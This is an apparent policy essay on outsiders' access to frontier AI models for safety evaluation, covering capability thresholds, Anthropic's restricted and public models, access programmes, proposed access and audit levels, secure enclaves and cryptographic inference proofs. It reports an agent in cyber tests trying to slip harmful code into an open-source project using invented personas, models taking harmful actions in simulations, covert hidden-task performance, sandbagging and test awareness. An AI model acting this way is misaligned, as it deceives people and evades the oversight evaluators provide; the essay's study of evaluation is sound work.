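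This is a good argument for making it easy to take precautions, but a weaker one for leaving the decision entirely to the company. A developer that declares in good faith that a model has crossed a threshold loses little by letting a vetted evaluator examine the evidence. The safeguards that OpenAI switched on were there to stop misuse, and a company can guard against misuse by users without keeping the evidence from evaluators.

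The remaining objection is that no outside body is equipped to decide. METR is among the most experienced evaluators. In November, its researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to automating research were becoming harder to measure. According to Brinsa, METR had about eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff for its study of Anthropic. It still had to rely on Anthropic's records, did not try the unreleased models itself, and did not reach a unanimous view.

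Anthropic was in much the same position. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". METR, with access to the company's data, estimated that research was moving at about twice its old pace. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. This suggests that outsiders lack access and authority more than competence, at least for this threshold. But METR is one small organisation and could not do the same for a dozen developers every few months.

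### Who else could decide

The most thorough remedy would take the decision away from developers. Anthropic thinks its recommendations for the industry would work best if third parties governed all the relevant frontier developers and decided which of them had to make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case was good enough. It suggests that standards organisations and auditors could do some of this work by voluntary agreement until governments set up such a system.

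An outside body would have found the close calls of 2026 almost as hard. In July it would have faced the same estimate of 1.97 and the same dispute about causes. But it would have had no product to release or prospectus to write, and it could have applied one standard to every company. Without continuous access to internal data, though, it would mostly ratify what developers told it. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report and whatever else the company knows. A subpoena would give public officials the evidence only once, and it would not give them the staff to interpret the next set of figures.

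A less ambitious remedy is to require outside review whatever the company concludes about the threshold. Anthropic did something similar with its own reports when it could no longer confidently rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. It promised a sabotage report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not that model had crossed it. The same approach would suit outside review, and would remove any incentive to deny that a threshold has been crossed.

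Such a rule needs a trigger that people can check. A June policy proposal by Anthropic (2026) would apply its obligations to any company that trains models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company can't avoid these criteria by deciding that its model is safe. The criteria are crude, since they would cover a large but harmless model and miss a small dangerous one. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capability may eventually make sense as training dangerous models takes less computing power.

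Outside reviews could also follow a regular schedule. METR (2025) planned periodic assessments of whole companies that would not be tied to a single model. This would particularly suit the threshold for automated research, which concerns the pace of a company's progress, because nobody would have to decide whether a forecast counts as a model. Reviewers would spend time on companies and periods in which little had changed, but those reviews could be short. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. Their review was relatively lightweight and relied only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic commissioned it before declaring that any threshold had been crossed. But Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, so a rule that required only a review would leave the company a lot of discretion.

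As a third remedy, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can already demand a review of any Risk Report. The trustees receive each report and the internal feedback on it, so they could notice when the private version contained more doubts than the public one. They could also end the argument about the November determination by asking for a review of the next report. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that competitors' models already create similar risks, the trust and the board must both approve the Risk Report.

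This remedy works only if the trust asks for an outside review, and according to Mowshowitz, it had not done so when the August report came out. The trust may also lack the independence to insist on one. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as giving Anthropic's founders and employees together enough votes to overrule the trust, and regards the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A review that the trust demands can also be kept from the public.

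Reviewing models on a fixed schedule is the most practical of these remedies for now. Nobody has to agree on whether a model is at 1.97 or 2, and an evaluator like METR can do the review with access that Anthropic has already shown it can give. The trustees' power is a useful addition for urgent cases between reviews. Having an outsider decide whether a threshold has been crossed matters more for decisions that a review can't make, such as whether a company may release a model at all.

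None of the three stops a company from restricting outsiders' access on the grounds that a threshold has been declared crossed. To prevent that, the company would have to agree on the evaluators' access before anyone knew the result, and keep to that agreement whatever the result was.

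## Do outside researchers in fact get less access to the most capable models?

How much outsiders see has depended more on who they are than on any fixed rule. Between 2023 and late 2026, a few professional evaluators learned more about the models they tested, and security teams got exemptions from the safeguards. Academics without a special agreement can still buy access to the newest public models, but if they study hacking, biology or how to build AI systems, the safeguards may limit them to an older one.

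### What evaluators got before release

Most of the table below concerns Anthropic, which describes outside tests in its system cards, so it is weaker evidence about other developers.

| Model | Outside testers | What they had | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models in general, 2023 | Various auditors | Queries and a little background information | Unclear |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 2025 | External evaluators | Unclear | About a week |
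| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Apollo Research, UK AI Security Institute | Unclear | Less than a week |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Several groups, including government organisations | Enough to test hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of control | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | METR | Queries and a little extra information | METR wanted more |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Enough to test hacking, safeguards, alignment and how easily people can monitor its reasoning | Unclear |
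| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR, but not the UK institute | Tests of the model, a staff interview and a source METR could not disclose | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | METR | Queries to an early version and some information | Unclear |

Access had improved a little by January 2026, when Charnock and colleagues noted that some evaluators had been able to read a model's chain of thought and had been given more time. But access remained inconsistent, and evaluators usually had only days, well short of the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice.

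Developers have practical reasons for keeping evaluations short. Someone at the company has to supervise the evaluators, and a long test may delay the release. The model may also change before release, so evaluators who start a month early may test something quite different from what the public gets. Letting them check the final version as well would address this better than limiting them to a week.

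METR's test of Mythos 5 illustrates how little a brief test can settle. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, METR ran an early version on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do. But Mythos 5 completed some tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed, and METR did not have enough hard tasks to find the limit. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident answer would take more time, tests and information. Anthropic considered this consistent with its own view that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for automated research. The result is consistent with that view but supports it only weakly, because the test found no upper limit on what the model could do.

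METR learned more about the next model, Mythos 5.1. It interviewed an Anthropic researcher and used another source that it couldn't disclose, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. METR found that the model's gains in some of the skills needed for AI research were above trend, but that its judgement was weaker than an expert's. METR said it was not checking whether Anthropic had met any threshold in its policies.

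The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, got less access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 than to earlier models. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with early safeguards, data from its classifiers and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Anthropic used the researchers' findings to improve its defences. The institute tested Mythos 5 in June 2026, but Anthropic did not let it test Mythos 5.1 before release, Ticong reports, citing the Financial Times.

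The reason is unclear. It may be that only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at first, although the institute had tested Mythos 5 under a similar restriction. Another possible reason is an incident that the institute reported a few weeks earlier. In cybersecurity tests, it recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of the actions involved Mythos 5. One agent tried to get harmful code into a genuine open-source project and invented people to persuade the maintainer. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the cyber safeguards. After the incident, Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring.

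The incident is evidence that testing a dangerous model can itself be dangerous, even if nobody leaks or misuses anything. It also supports deep testing, because the institute saw what the model would do without its usual safeguards. If the incident was the reason for excluding the institute from the next test, stronger containment would have dealt with the same problem with less loss of scrutiny.

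### Who can get the restricted models

A company can also restrict a model after testing it. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, though it said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this. The company wanted defenders to find and repair weaknesses before others could exploit them.

Mythos 5 is a similar case. Anthropic placed it in the lower of two cybersecurity tiers in its legal compliance framework and judged, with much less certainty than for earlier models, that it fell short of the threshold for novel biological weapons. Anthropic still restricted both cybersecurity and biological uses. So a company may narrow access before it decides that a model has formally crossed a threshold.

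The number of organisations with access rose, fell and rose again during 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company extended its programme for Mythos Preview from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, in more than fifteen countries. Mythos 5 came out in June but then became unavailable for a time, until Anthropic restored it to some US organisations with the US government's approval. By November, vetted security teams and life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

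Since June, every Mythos model has had a public counterpart called Fable, which has the same weights but stricter safeguards. When a request to Fable touches a restricted subject, the system blocks it or passes it to an older model from Anthropic's Opus line. When the safeguards aren't triggered, the two perform about equally well. On one set of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Someone who wants to know whether the model flatters its users can therefore learn nearly as much from Fable as from Mythos.

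Security work is different, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers of exemption from the safeguards. All three include Mythos models.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming weaknesses | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
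| Specialized Access | High-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 |

Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the lowest tier within two days, so an independent bug hunter may now quickly get access to a more capable model than the one Anthropic limited to about 50 organisations in April.

Other companies also restrict models. Gemini 4 Carbon was open only to selected Google users when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first in October 2026. Companies keep some models entirely internal, such as the one Anthropic called Model 2 in August. A few evaluators have worked inside AI companies since March 2026, but other outsiders can't study these internal models.

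### Where an alignment researcher fits

Academic alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue the goals their developers intended, don't clearly fit any of the categories above, although the rules don't exclude them. A university can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, and individual researchers can apply for its lowest tier, but applicants must describe the security work they plan to do. Approval normally covers work on the applicant's own code, products and infrastructure, as well as independent searches for bugs.

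A university lab that wants to measure how well Mythos writes exploits would need Red Team Access. Anthropic lists the evidence it expects from company red teams, testing firms and government teams that apply. The list has no separate entry for academic labs. A lab might still get access, but it would have to show that it resembles a professional hacking team.

A lab that studies deception would gain little from the programme even if it were accepted. It would have fewer requests blocked, but the experiments by Che, Taylor and their colleagues suggest that it most needs permission to fine-tune the model, which the programme doesn't offer. The programme also doesn't let researchers see or change the activations, which the lab would need to do to study evaluation awareness.

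Programmes aimed at researchers mainly make public models cheaper. OpenAI's programme is open to academics who study ways to reduce AI risks, so alignment researchers should qualify. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, they can get up to $1,000 in credits, valid for a year on publicly available models. Anthropic offers up to $50,000 in credits per project to scientists in a range of fields. It has also invited alignment researchers to request access to its programming interface by emailing a short research plan.

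More credit lets researchers who query a model detect rarer behaviours, but it doesn't let them see the model's activations. At the $40 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Mythos 5.2, $1,000 buys about 50,000 answers of 500 tokens each, ignoring the cost of the questions. If a behaviour never appears in those answers, a researcher can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about 60 in a million. With $50,000, the limit would be about 1.2 in a million.

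### How safeguards affect legitimate research

Safeguards can make it impossible to measure the ability they restrict. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, which divides a working attack on a web browser's JavaScript engine into 16 steps and counts how many a model completes. With its safeguards off and with prompts to keep trying, Mythos 5 completed 10.75 steps on average. Opus 4.8 completed 5.56. When Anthropic ran the test with Fable's safeguards on, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts.

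An academic who ran the same test on Fable in a setting that falls back to Opus 4.8 would get roughly the Opus score, about half of what the underlying model can achieve. The academic would know that another model had answered, because Anthropic tells users when this happens. By default, researchers who use the API instead get a refusal with a reason.

Biologists face a similar limit. In August 2026, Anthropic said that researchers in biology and chemistry would have to keep using Opus models for now, because Fable blocked professional questions in those fields. Anthropic was setting up an access programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. The block delays medical research and prevents biosecurity specialists from checking for themselves what help the newest model gives.

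Anthropic briefly used a hidden safeguard for a third subject, the development of frontier AI. When Fable 5 came out on 9 June, Anthropic wrote in the 319-page system card that the model would give weaker help with such requests without telling the user. Anthropic argued that this would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing models. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

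Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote that the policy showed Anthropic to be "anti-science, and therefore anti-progress and anti-safety" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research. The next day the company apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible, but warned that this might cause more false alarms. These requests now go to an Opus model or get a refusal, like those on other restricted subjects.

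The critics were right to object to the secrecy. A hidden reduction in quality would have especially harmed evaluators, who could have recorded a low score and concluded that the model lacked the ability. The 0.03% figure was also less reassuring than it sounds, because the affected requests would have come from a small group. If one user in a thousand did this kind of work and everyone sent the same number of requests, 0.03% of all traffic would be 30% of that group's requests.

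Making the safeguard visible ends the deception, but Anthropic still has to decide which work to restrict. It says the safeguard targets only work such as building pretraining pipelines, distributed training systems and AI chips, and should not affect most AI research. But a safety researcher who wants to train a model that lacks dangerous knowledge also has to build a pretraining pipeline.

The documented exemptions mostly help people who do security work. Cycode, which sells security software, announced that it had gained access to Claude's full dual-use abilities, meaning those useful for both attack and defence. The UK institute tested Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards switched off. Both cases suggest that Anthropic can relax its safeguards for people it trusts, so the lack of a category for safety research looks more like a choice or an oversight than a technical limit.

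### What researchers use instead

Researchers who need deep access usually turn to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They can then study activations, calculate gradients and fine-tune the models without asking permission. Che's, Taylor's and Sheshadri's teams all used versions of Llama, even though Taylor's included people from a government institute and from Anthropic. Anthropic tells applicants to its Fellows Program, which funds four months of safety research, that they will mainly use open-source models and public interfaces. More than 80% of earlier fellows produced papers, so researchers can do useful work this way.

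Another advantage of open-weight models is that a company can't withdraw a copy someone has already downloaded. A closed model may disappear when its developer replaces it, and Charnock and colleagues consider continued access to the same model important for repeating other people's experiments.

Some outsiders study the companies' documentation instead of the models. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a centre at the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with Anthropic's earlier ones and with those of OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the cards are. This kind of work can expose a claim that nobody could check, but it can't show whether the claim is true.

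Methods developed on weaker models probably carry over to the strongest ones better than measurements do. If fine-tuning on one correct answer exposes sandbagging in Llama, it is worth trying on Mythos. But Llama's rate of misbehavior is a poor guide to Mythos's, since even closely related models can differ greatly. In one simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, according to Ticong, while Mythos 5.1, released less than three months later, did so in about 30%. Anthropic found, though, that Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview on a test of carrying out a hidden task without getting caught. A researcher who relied on the older models would have overestimated the first danger and underestimated the second.

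Researchers can't answer some questions by studying a substitute model. If only the newest models can finish a difficult research project, researchers have to test those models to learn whether a model that can finish it will cheat along the way.

### Who has gained access and who has lost it

Breadth and depth have not moved in the same direction, and the change has been different for each group.

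Access has broadened most for security teams. They still only query the model, but with fewer safeguards, which is the access they need to find weaknesses in their own systems.

METR's access to information has deepened much more than its access to models. It could use Anthropic's internal data and staff for its study of AI research, but it tested Mythos 5.2 through a query interface. The UK institute had unusually deep access in 2025 and then missed a release in 2026. The missed release shows that even a government institute with a good record depends on the developer's consent, though one case does not establish a trend.

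Academics without an agreement are the clearest case of access shrinking as models become more dangerous. As many of them have access as ever, because anyone can pay for Fable, but they can see less of what the newest model can do in the restricted subjects.

Some outsiders do get less access to the most capable models, but danger alone doesn't explain which ones, since Anthropic is giving independent bug hunters a model with fewer safeguards. Access has gone mostly to people who can use a model to defend something, and much less to people who want to find out what is wrong with the model itself.

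### Should developers choose alone?

Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, published a proposal to take part of this choice away from developers. Four people at Comcast, an American cable company, wrote the proposal, which covers models with advanced hacking abilities. They argue that no single company, however well-meaning, should decide who gets early access.

They follow the example of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the rules under which someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and allows time to fix it. Before those rules existed, researchers sometimes published flaws immediately, and companies sometimes denied the flaws or treated the researchers as criminals. The rules gave defenders time and honest researchers legal protection.

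The paper describes three dangers in letting each developer decide who gets access. A developer doesn't know all the equipment that hospitals, power companies and telephone networks depend on, so it may overlook an entire sector. Companies that get early access gain an advantage over competitors, who can't tell whether they were left out because of risk or because they lacked personal connections. And if developers release powerful tools faster than defenders can use them, everyone may be less safe.

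They want public rules on who is eligible, what participants must do, in what order they get access, who coordinates the process, and who sets and enforces the terms. They think existing American bodies could run the process without a new licensing system.

Comcast would probably benefit from the proposal, which favours the kind of infrastructure it operates. The argument could still be right, and its point about overlooked sectors is strong. Anthropic has already moved some way towards the proposal by publishing its tiers and the evidence it wants from applicants, though it still makes most of the decisions.

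Developers have good reasons to want to keep control over who gets access. The proposal itself accepts that private companies have broad discretion over their own products. A developer also knows which abilities are most dangerous, can watch for misuse and can cut off a customer within minutes, whereas a committee might take weeks. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees a violation. Speed is a good argument for letting the developer suspend someone in an emergency, but it does not justify letting the developer alone decide who is eligible.

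Involving someone besides the developer does not guarantee wider access either. The US government took part in decisions about Mythos 5, and afterwards the model was available to fewer countries than Mythos Preview had been.

The greater difficulty for safety researchers is that the proposal is designed for defenders. It would favour organisations whose disruption would threaten national security, the economy or public safety, and those whose technology puts them in a unique position to find something important. A power company would qualify easily, but a university lab that studies deceptive models probably would not unless the rules also counted an applicant's chance of finding a fault in the model itself.

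## Could access be made to deepen as models become more dangerous?

Deciding who gets access still leaves open how much they may see. In January 2026 two groups published schemes under which outsiders could see more as the risk grew. Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels for testing a model for dangerous capabilities. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, proposed four assurance levels for audits of a whole company. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, launched AVERI together with a paper on how such audits should work, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). (The abbreviations, AL and AAL, look like Anthropic's ASL, but an ASL describes how well a company guards a model, while these levels describe how closely outsiders examine it.)

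### Three levels of access to a model

Each access level combines access to the model, information about it, and time. AL1 is black-box, AL2 is grey-box and AL3 is white-box. Each level includes everything in the one below it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Queries to the model, to helpful-only versions and to versions saved during training; the chain of thought; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; output probabilities; control over how the model picks each word; the filters' verdicts | All activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any goal; tests of the filters on their own |
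| Information | Dangerous topics in the training data; the model's standing instructions; how the safeguards work and perform; assurances about the company's own tests | How the company ran its tests; the released product's settings and tools | Detailed contents of the training data; full test reports and transcripts; the scores at which filters act |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
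| Releases it might suit | Minor updates, or new models that pose little risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the evaluation |

Even AL1 would improve on recent practice, because evaluators have usually had only days of access. But evaluators with AL1 could still miss abilities that a model withholds. Che's and Taylor's teams exposed such abilities best by fine-tuning, which starts at AL2, so the step from AL1 to AL2 probably matters most for judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

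Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. At various times, companies have let outsiders fine-tune models on their own data, adjust some settings and see output probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given British and American government institutes several versions of their safety classifiers and told them about known weaknesses. There is less precedent for AL3. In January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, and of no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days.

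They call the levels descriptive. A company can choose its own level and mix them, for instance by giving evaluators deep access to a model but little information about its training. They leave the question of when evaluators need deeper access to later research. The scheme therefore gives companies and evaluators a shared vocabulary, but it doesn't require any company to deepen access as its models become more dangerous.

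The suggested uses are also partly circular, because the right level depends on how much more capable a model is, which is one of the things the evaluation is supposed to find out. A model that hid a new ability would look like a minor update, so its evaluators might get AL1, the level at which they would be least likely to discover the ability. Version numbers don't solve this, since Mythos 5.1 behaved very differently from Mythos 5 in some tests. A safer rule would make AL2 the default for new models and reserve AL1 for small changes to a model that evaluators had already examined at AL2.

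### Four levels of confidence in a company

AVERI's levels show how much other people can rely on an auditor's conclusions. The auditors look at released models, models that only employees use, security, computing hardware, and how staff make decisions about safety.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | What they could catch | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, output scores, some internal documents and key staff | Glaring faults; they take much of what the company tells them on trust | $300,000 to $600,000 |
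| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, full safety cases, samples of training logs, staff from several departments | Carelessness, and policies that staff don't follow | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, internal messages about safety, anything else that concerns them | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
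| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus surprise inspections and tamper-evident records from the hardware | Determined, well-funded deception | Several million dollars a year |

AVERI recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. One possible definition of the most advanced developers is companies that, in the past year, have produced a system no more than three months behind the state of the art. AVERI thought that AAL-2 would become practical by mid-2026 and that, if large investments began soon, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. AAL-4 is for situations like a US-China agreement on AI safety, in which each side would suspect the other of cheating.

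METR's 2026 study of Anthropic came close to AAL-2 in its access to data and staff, but not in its access to models.

AAL-2 auditors also check that the model they examined is the one the company provides to users. This check may be cheap. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to identify a model by asking it factual questions at the edge of its knowledge, where even its repeated mistakes are distinctive. Across 16 commercial services, the method detected all 155 financially worthwhile substitutions of one model for another and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. After some preparation, each check of GPT-6 Astra cost about 67 cents. The method detects a change of model, so it probably wouldn't reveal that a company had loosened a filter around the same one.

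### How the two schemes differ

Charnock and colleagues designed their levels for evaluations of a particular model, usually before its release. AVERI's auditors examine the company, so they have a reason to look at models the company never plans to release. They can also keep watching after a release, which matters because models may behave differently for different people. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that in August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit lab, found that models tended to answer more cautiously when they had signs that the user worked at an AI company. The effects were small on average.

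Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour without the model detecting the audit. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of ordinary use don't help to anticipate new problems. Both are probably right, in which case auditors need to test models before release and monitor them afterwards.

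Chiodo also thinks that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. AVERI includes staff interviews from AAL-1 upwards. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint someone to coordinate with evaluators, but their access levels don't include interviews. An evaluator with AL3 could have every test transcript and still not know why the company had dropped a particular test.

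Charnock and colleagues base the access level mainly on how capable and risky a particular release is, whereas AVERI bases the assurance level on how much harm a mistaken conclusion could do and how strongly the company is tempted to cut corners. Companies choose their own access level under Charnock and colleagues' scheme. AVERI doesn't settle who should choose the assurance level, but it wants governments to require audits at a stated level before they buy AI for uses such as health and defence.

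### One company, two releases

Suppose a company plans two releases in one year. In March it will release version 4.1, a cheaper update of a model it already sells, with similar test scores. In September it will release version 5, which, in the company's own tests, can break into networks that version 4 could not.

Under the access levels, version 4.1 would probably get AL1. The evaluators would start in early February and repeat the tests they ran on version 4, with the filters on and off. After four weeks, they could report that prompting had revealed no new dangerous ability.

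Version 5 might get AL2, because its capabilities have jumped significantly, or AL3, if the company's decision to release it depends on the evaluation. The company would decide which. Suppose the model's biology scores have hardly changed while its hacking scores have risen sharply. With AL2, the evaluators could fine-tune it on a few correct biology answers to see whether it was holding back. With AL3, they could also suppress the internal signs that it recognises a test and see whether its behaviour got worse. To finish by September, they would have to start in July or early August, when the company might still be training the model.

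An audit under AVERI's scheme would continue between releases. Suppose the company agreed in January to an AAL-2 audit lasting all year. In March, the auditors would check whether version 4.1 changed anything that their earlier conclusions depended on. In June, when employees began using version 5 in their own work, the auditors could examine how the company had approved this use, three months before the public release. But they would probably have to rely on the company to tell them about version 5, since AAL-2 auditors can't reliably find a system that a company hides. In September, they would repeat a sample of the company's tests and interview staff to find out whether anyone had skipped a step in the release procedure.

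Access deepens between March and September only under the first scheme. AAL-2 auditors would have grey-box access in both months, unless someone insisted on AAL-3. But their access would have been fixed in January, before anyone knew what version 5 could do, so the company could not use version 5's test results as a reason to reduce it.

The schemes would work well together. A standing AAL-2 audit would guarantee a minimum level of access, and the company could add AL3 access for any model that might have crossed a threshold.

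### Showing outsiders more without handing over the model

Developers have three main technical ways to protect a model while outsiders examine it.

| Method | What it protects | What it costs | Use on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface to the internals | The weights, which stay on the developer's servers | Staff time to build and supervise it | Partial, such as fine-tuning and output probabilities |
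| Secure enclave | The weights from the evaluator, and the questions from the developer | Less than 5% extra computing, plus legal work and code review | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for queries |
| Cryptographic proof | The evaluator against a switched model, and in some versions the secrecy of the weights | Far more computing than the answer itself, for an exact proof | Demonstrated on large open models |

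#### Interfaces

With an interface, the evaluator sends a request and the developer's servers return activations or gradients, or fine-tune a copy of the model for the evaluator to query. This only partly protects the model, because an evaluator can work out some details of its design from its output probabilities and might reconstruct parts of it with enough activations and gradients. The developer can also see the evaluator's questions.

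Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that many evaluators already receive direct access to weights for important tests, which seems to contradict Charnock and colleagues. But they add that this access tends to go only to evaluators with close ties to the developer, such as those it employs. If so, independent evaluators may still lack it.

#### Secure enclaves

Google used an enclave in its double-blind pilot, which Trask and colleagues describe. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key. It also signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running, so both sides can check that nobody has changed the program. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, each with the code needed to run them. Each side can hide part of its code, but the hidden part may use only approved functions that can't send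 data out. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs it and releases the results to the agreed recipients.

Google couldn't make all of its code inspectable in time for the pilot. AVERI, which ran one of the two evaluations, knowingly accepted this. Google's services also signed and verified the fingerprint, and the test ran in Google's cloud. This is a weakness in a system meant to keep the questions secret from Google.

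The pilot was still a big advance on a 2024 test, in which Anthropic and the UK institute tried an earlier version with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and five rows of test data. But Google ran a light model on a single graphics chip, while the largest models have more than a trillion parameters and need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues plan to try using multiple chips next.

The evaluators also got only black-box access. In principle, evaluators could use an enclave to run code that examined activations or fine-tuned the model. But both sides would have to approve the code, and Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code review are already the main bottleneck. Researchers looking for hidden behaviour often change their approach after seeing a result, so they might spend much of their time waiting for approval.

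#### Cryptographic proofs

To use a cryptographic proof, the developer first publishes a short code that commits it to one exact set of weights. The developer can then prove that a particular answer came from those weights. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about them.

Such proofs used to be too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that one system from 2024 would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters, after 23 days of preparation. In November 2026, Solberg proved a 4,096-token sequence from an open model with 32 billion parameters in about a minute and a half on one graphics chip (*Sable*, 2026). Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the original computation, and a proof for a request of that length costs about 6.4 cents. But they aren't zero-knowledge, so a company that used them for a closed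 model would leak the weights after about 20,000 proofs.

Anthropic's system, FlashProve, hides the weights. According to Solberg, it works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with about 400 billion parameters, though each proof normally checks only one token. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a version for commercial services that needs 32 to 64 bytes of storage per parameter, or roughly 13 to 26 terabytes for a model the size of Maverick. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes only milliseconds on a model with 7 billion parameters, but its proofs include some of the model's weights.

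A proof of this kind shows which model gave an answer. It would stop a company from testing one model and selling another, but it can't show that a model is hiding an ability.

Auditors could also use proofs to check how a company trained its models. AVERI wants such checks at AAL-3 so that a company can't conceal a large training run. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested proofs of training on models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. The proofs covered only part of a 512-token check and took between 16 and 131 seconds. Auditors would need proofs for far larger models to rule out a secret frontier model.

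Of the three methods, only interfaces have given outsiders a deeper view of frontier models so far. The other two mainly help people believe the results when they don't trust each other.

### Are there enough evaluators, and is there enough time?

Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't cover. Few organisations could put together such a team. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says that AVERI plans some pilot audits but isn't trying to become the auditor itself.

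Demand for outside safety auditors is about to grow. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

Expert time is a bigger constraint than money. At AVERI's rough price, one AAL-2 audit for each of the twelve companies that had frameworks in 2025 would cost about $12 million in total. But deeper evaluations take more expert time. A team with 48 working weeks a year can give twelve models four weeks each. If two of the models need twelve weeks each, the team has time for only six others at four weeks each.

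This is a good reason not to demand AL3 for every release, but it also supports giving evaluators deeper access to the most dangerous models. If experts are scarce, they should work on the models where a missed flaw would do the most harm, and have enough access to find it. AVERI also suggests training academics, including graduate students, to work on audits. This would add evaluators and give some university researchers access they now lack.

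Delay is a harder problem for developers. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November, so four weeks would have been a large part of the time between them. AL3 takes longer still. Evaluators can save some time by starting on versions saved during training, which AL1 includes, and then checking the final version. Output probabilities also save time on sampling. Auditors who already know the company don't have to start over with each release.

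Some delay would remain, and it would be longest for the most dangerous models. A long delay is easier to justify for these models than for a minor update, because a company can't undo the harm a dangerous model has already done. A company that fears losing customers to a faster rival could give evaluators the full period for its most dangerous models and let them finish routine checks on minor updates after release.

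### What if security falls behind?

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL3 when privacy-preserving tools can reliably support white-box access. If capabilities improve faster than these tools, a company could use this condition to postpone AL3 for the models that most need it. This seems a serious possibility, given the small scale of the enclave pilot.

AL2 depends much less on new technology. Charnock and colleagues think interfaces, confidentiality agreements and dividing sensitive work among several people would control most of the remaining risk. The experts in the RUSI study were more worried about letting outsiders change a model. A developer could reasonably respond by vetting evaluators more carefully and letting fewer of them fine-tune the model. This would reduce the breadth of access but preserve fine-tuning, the method that has worked best for finding hidden abilities.

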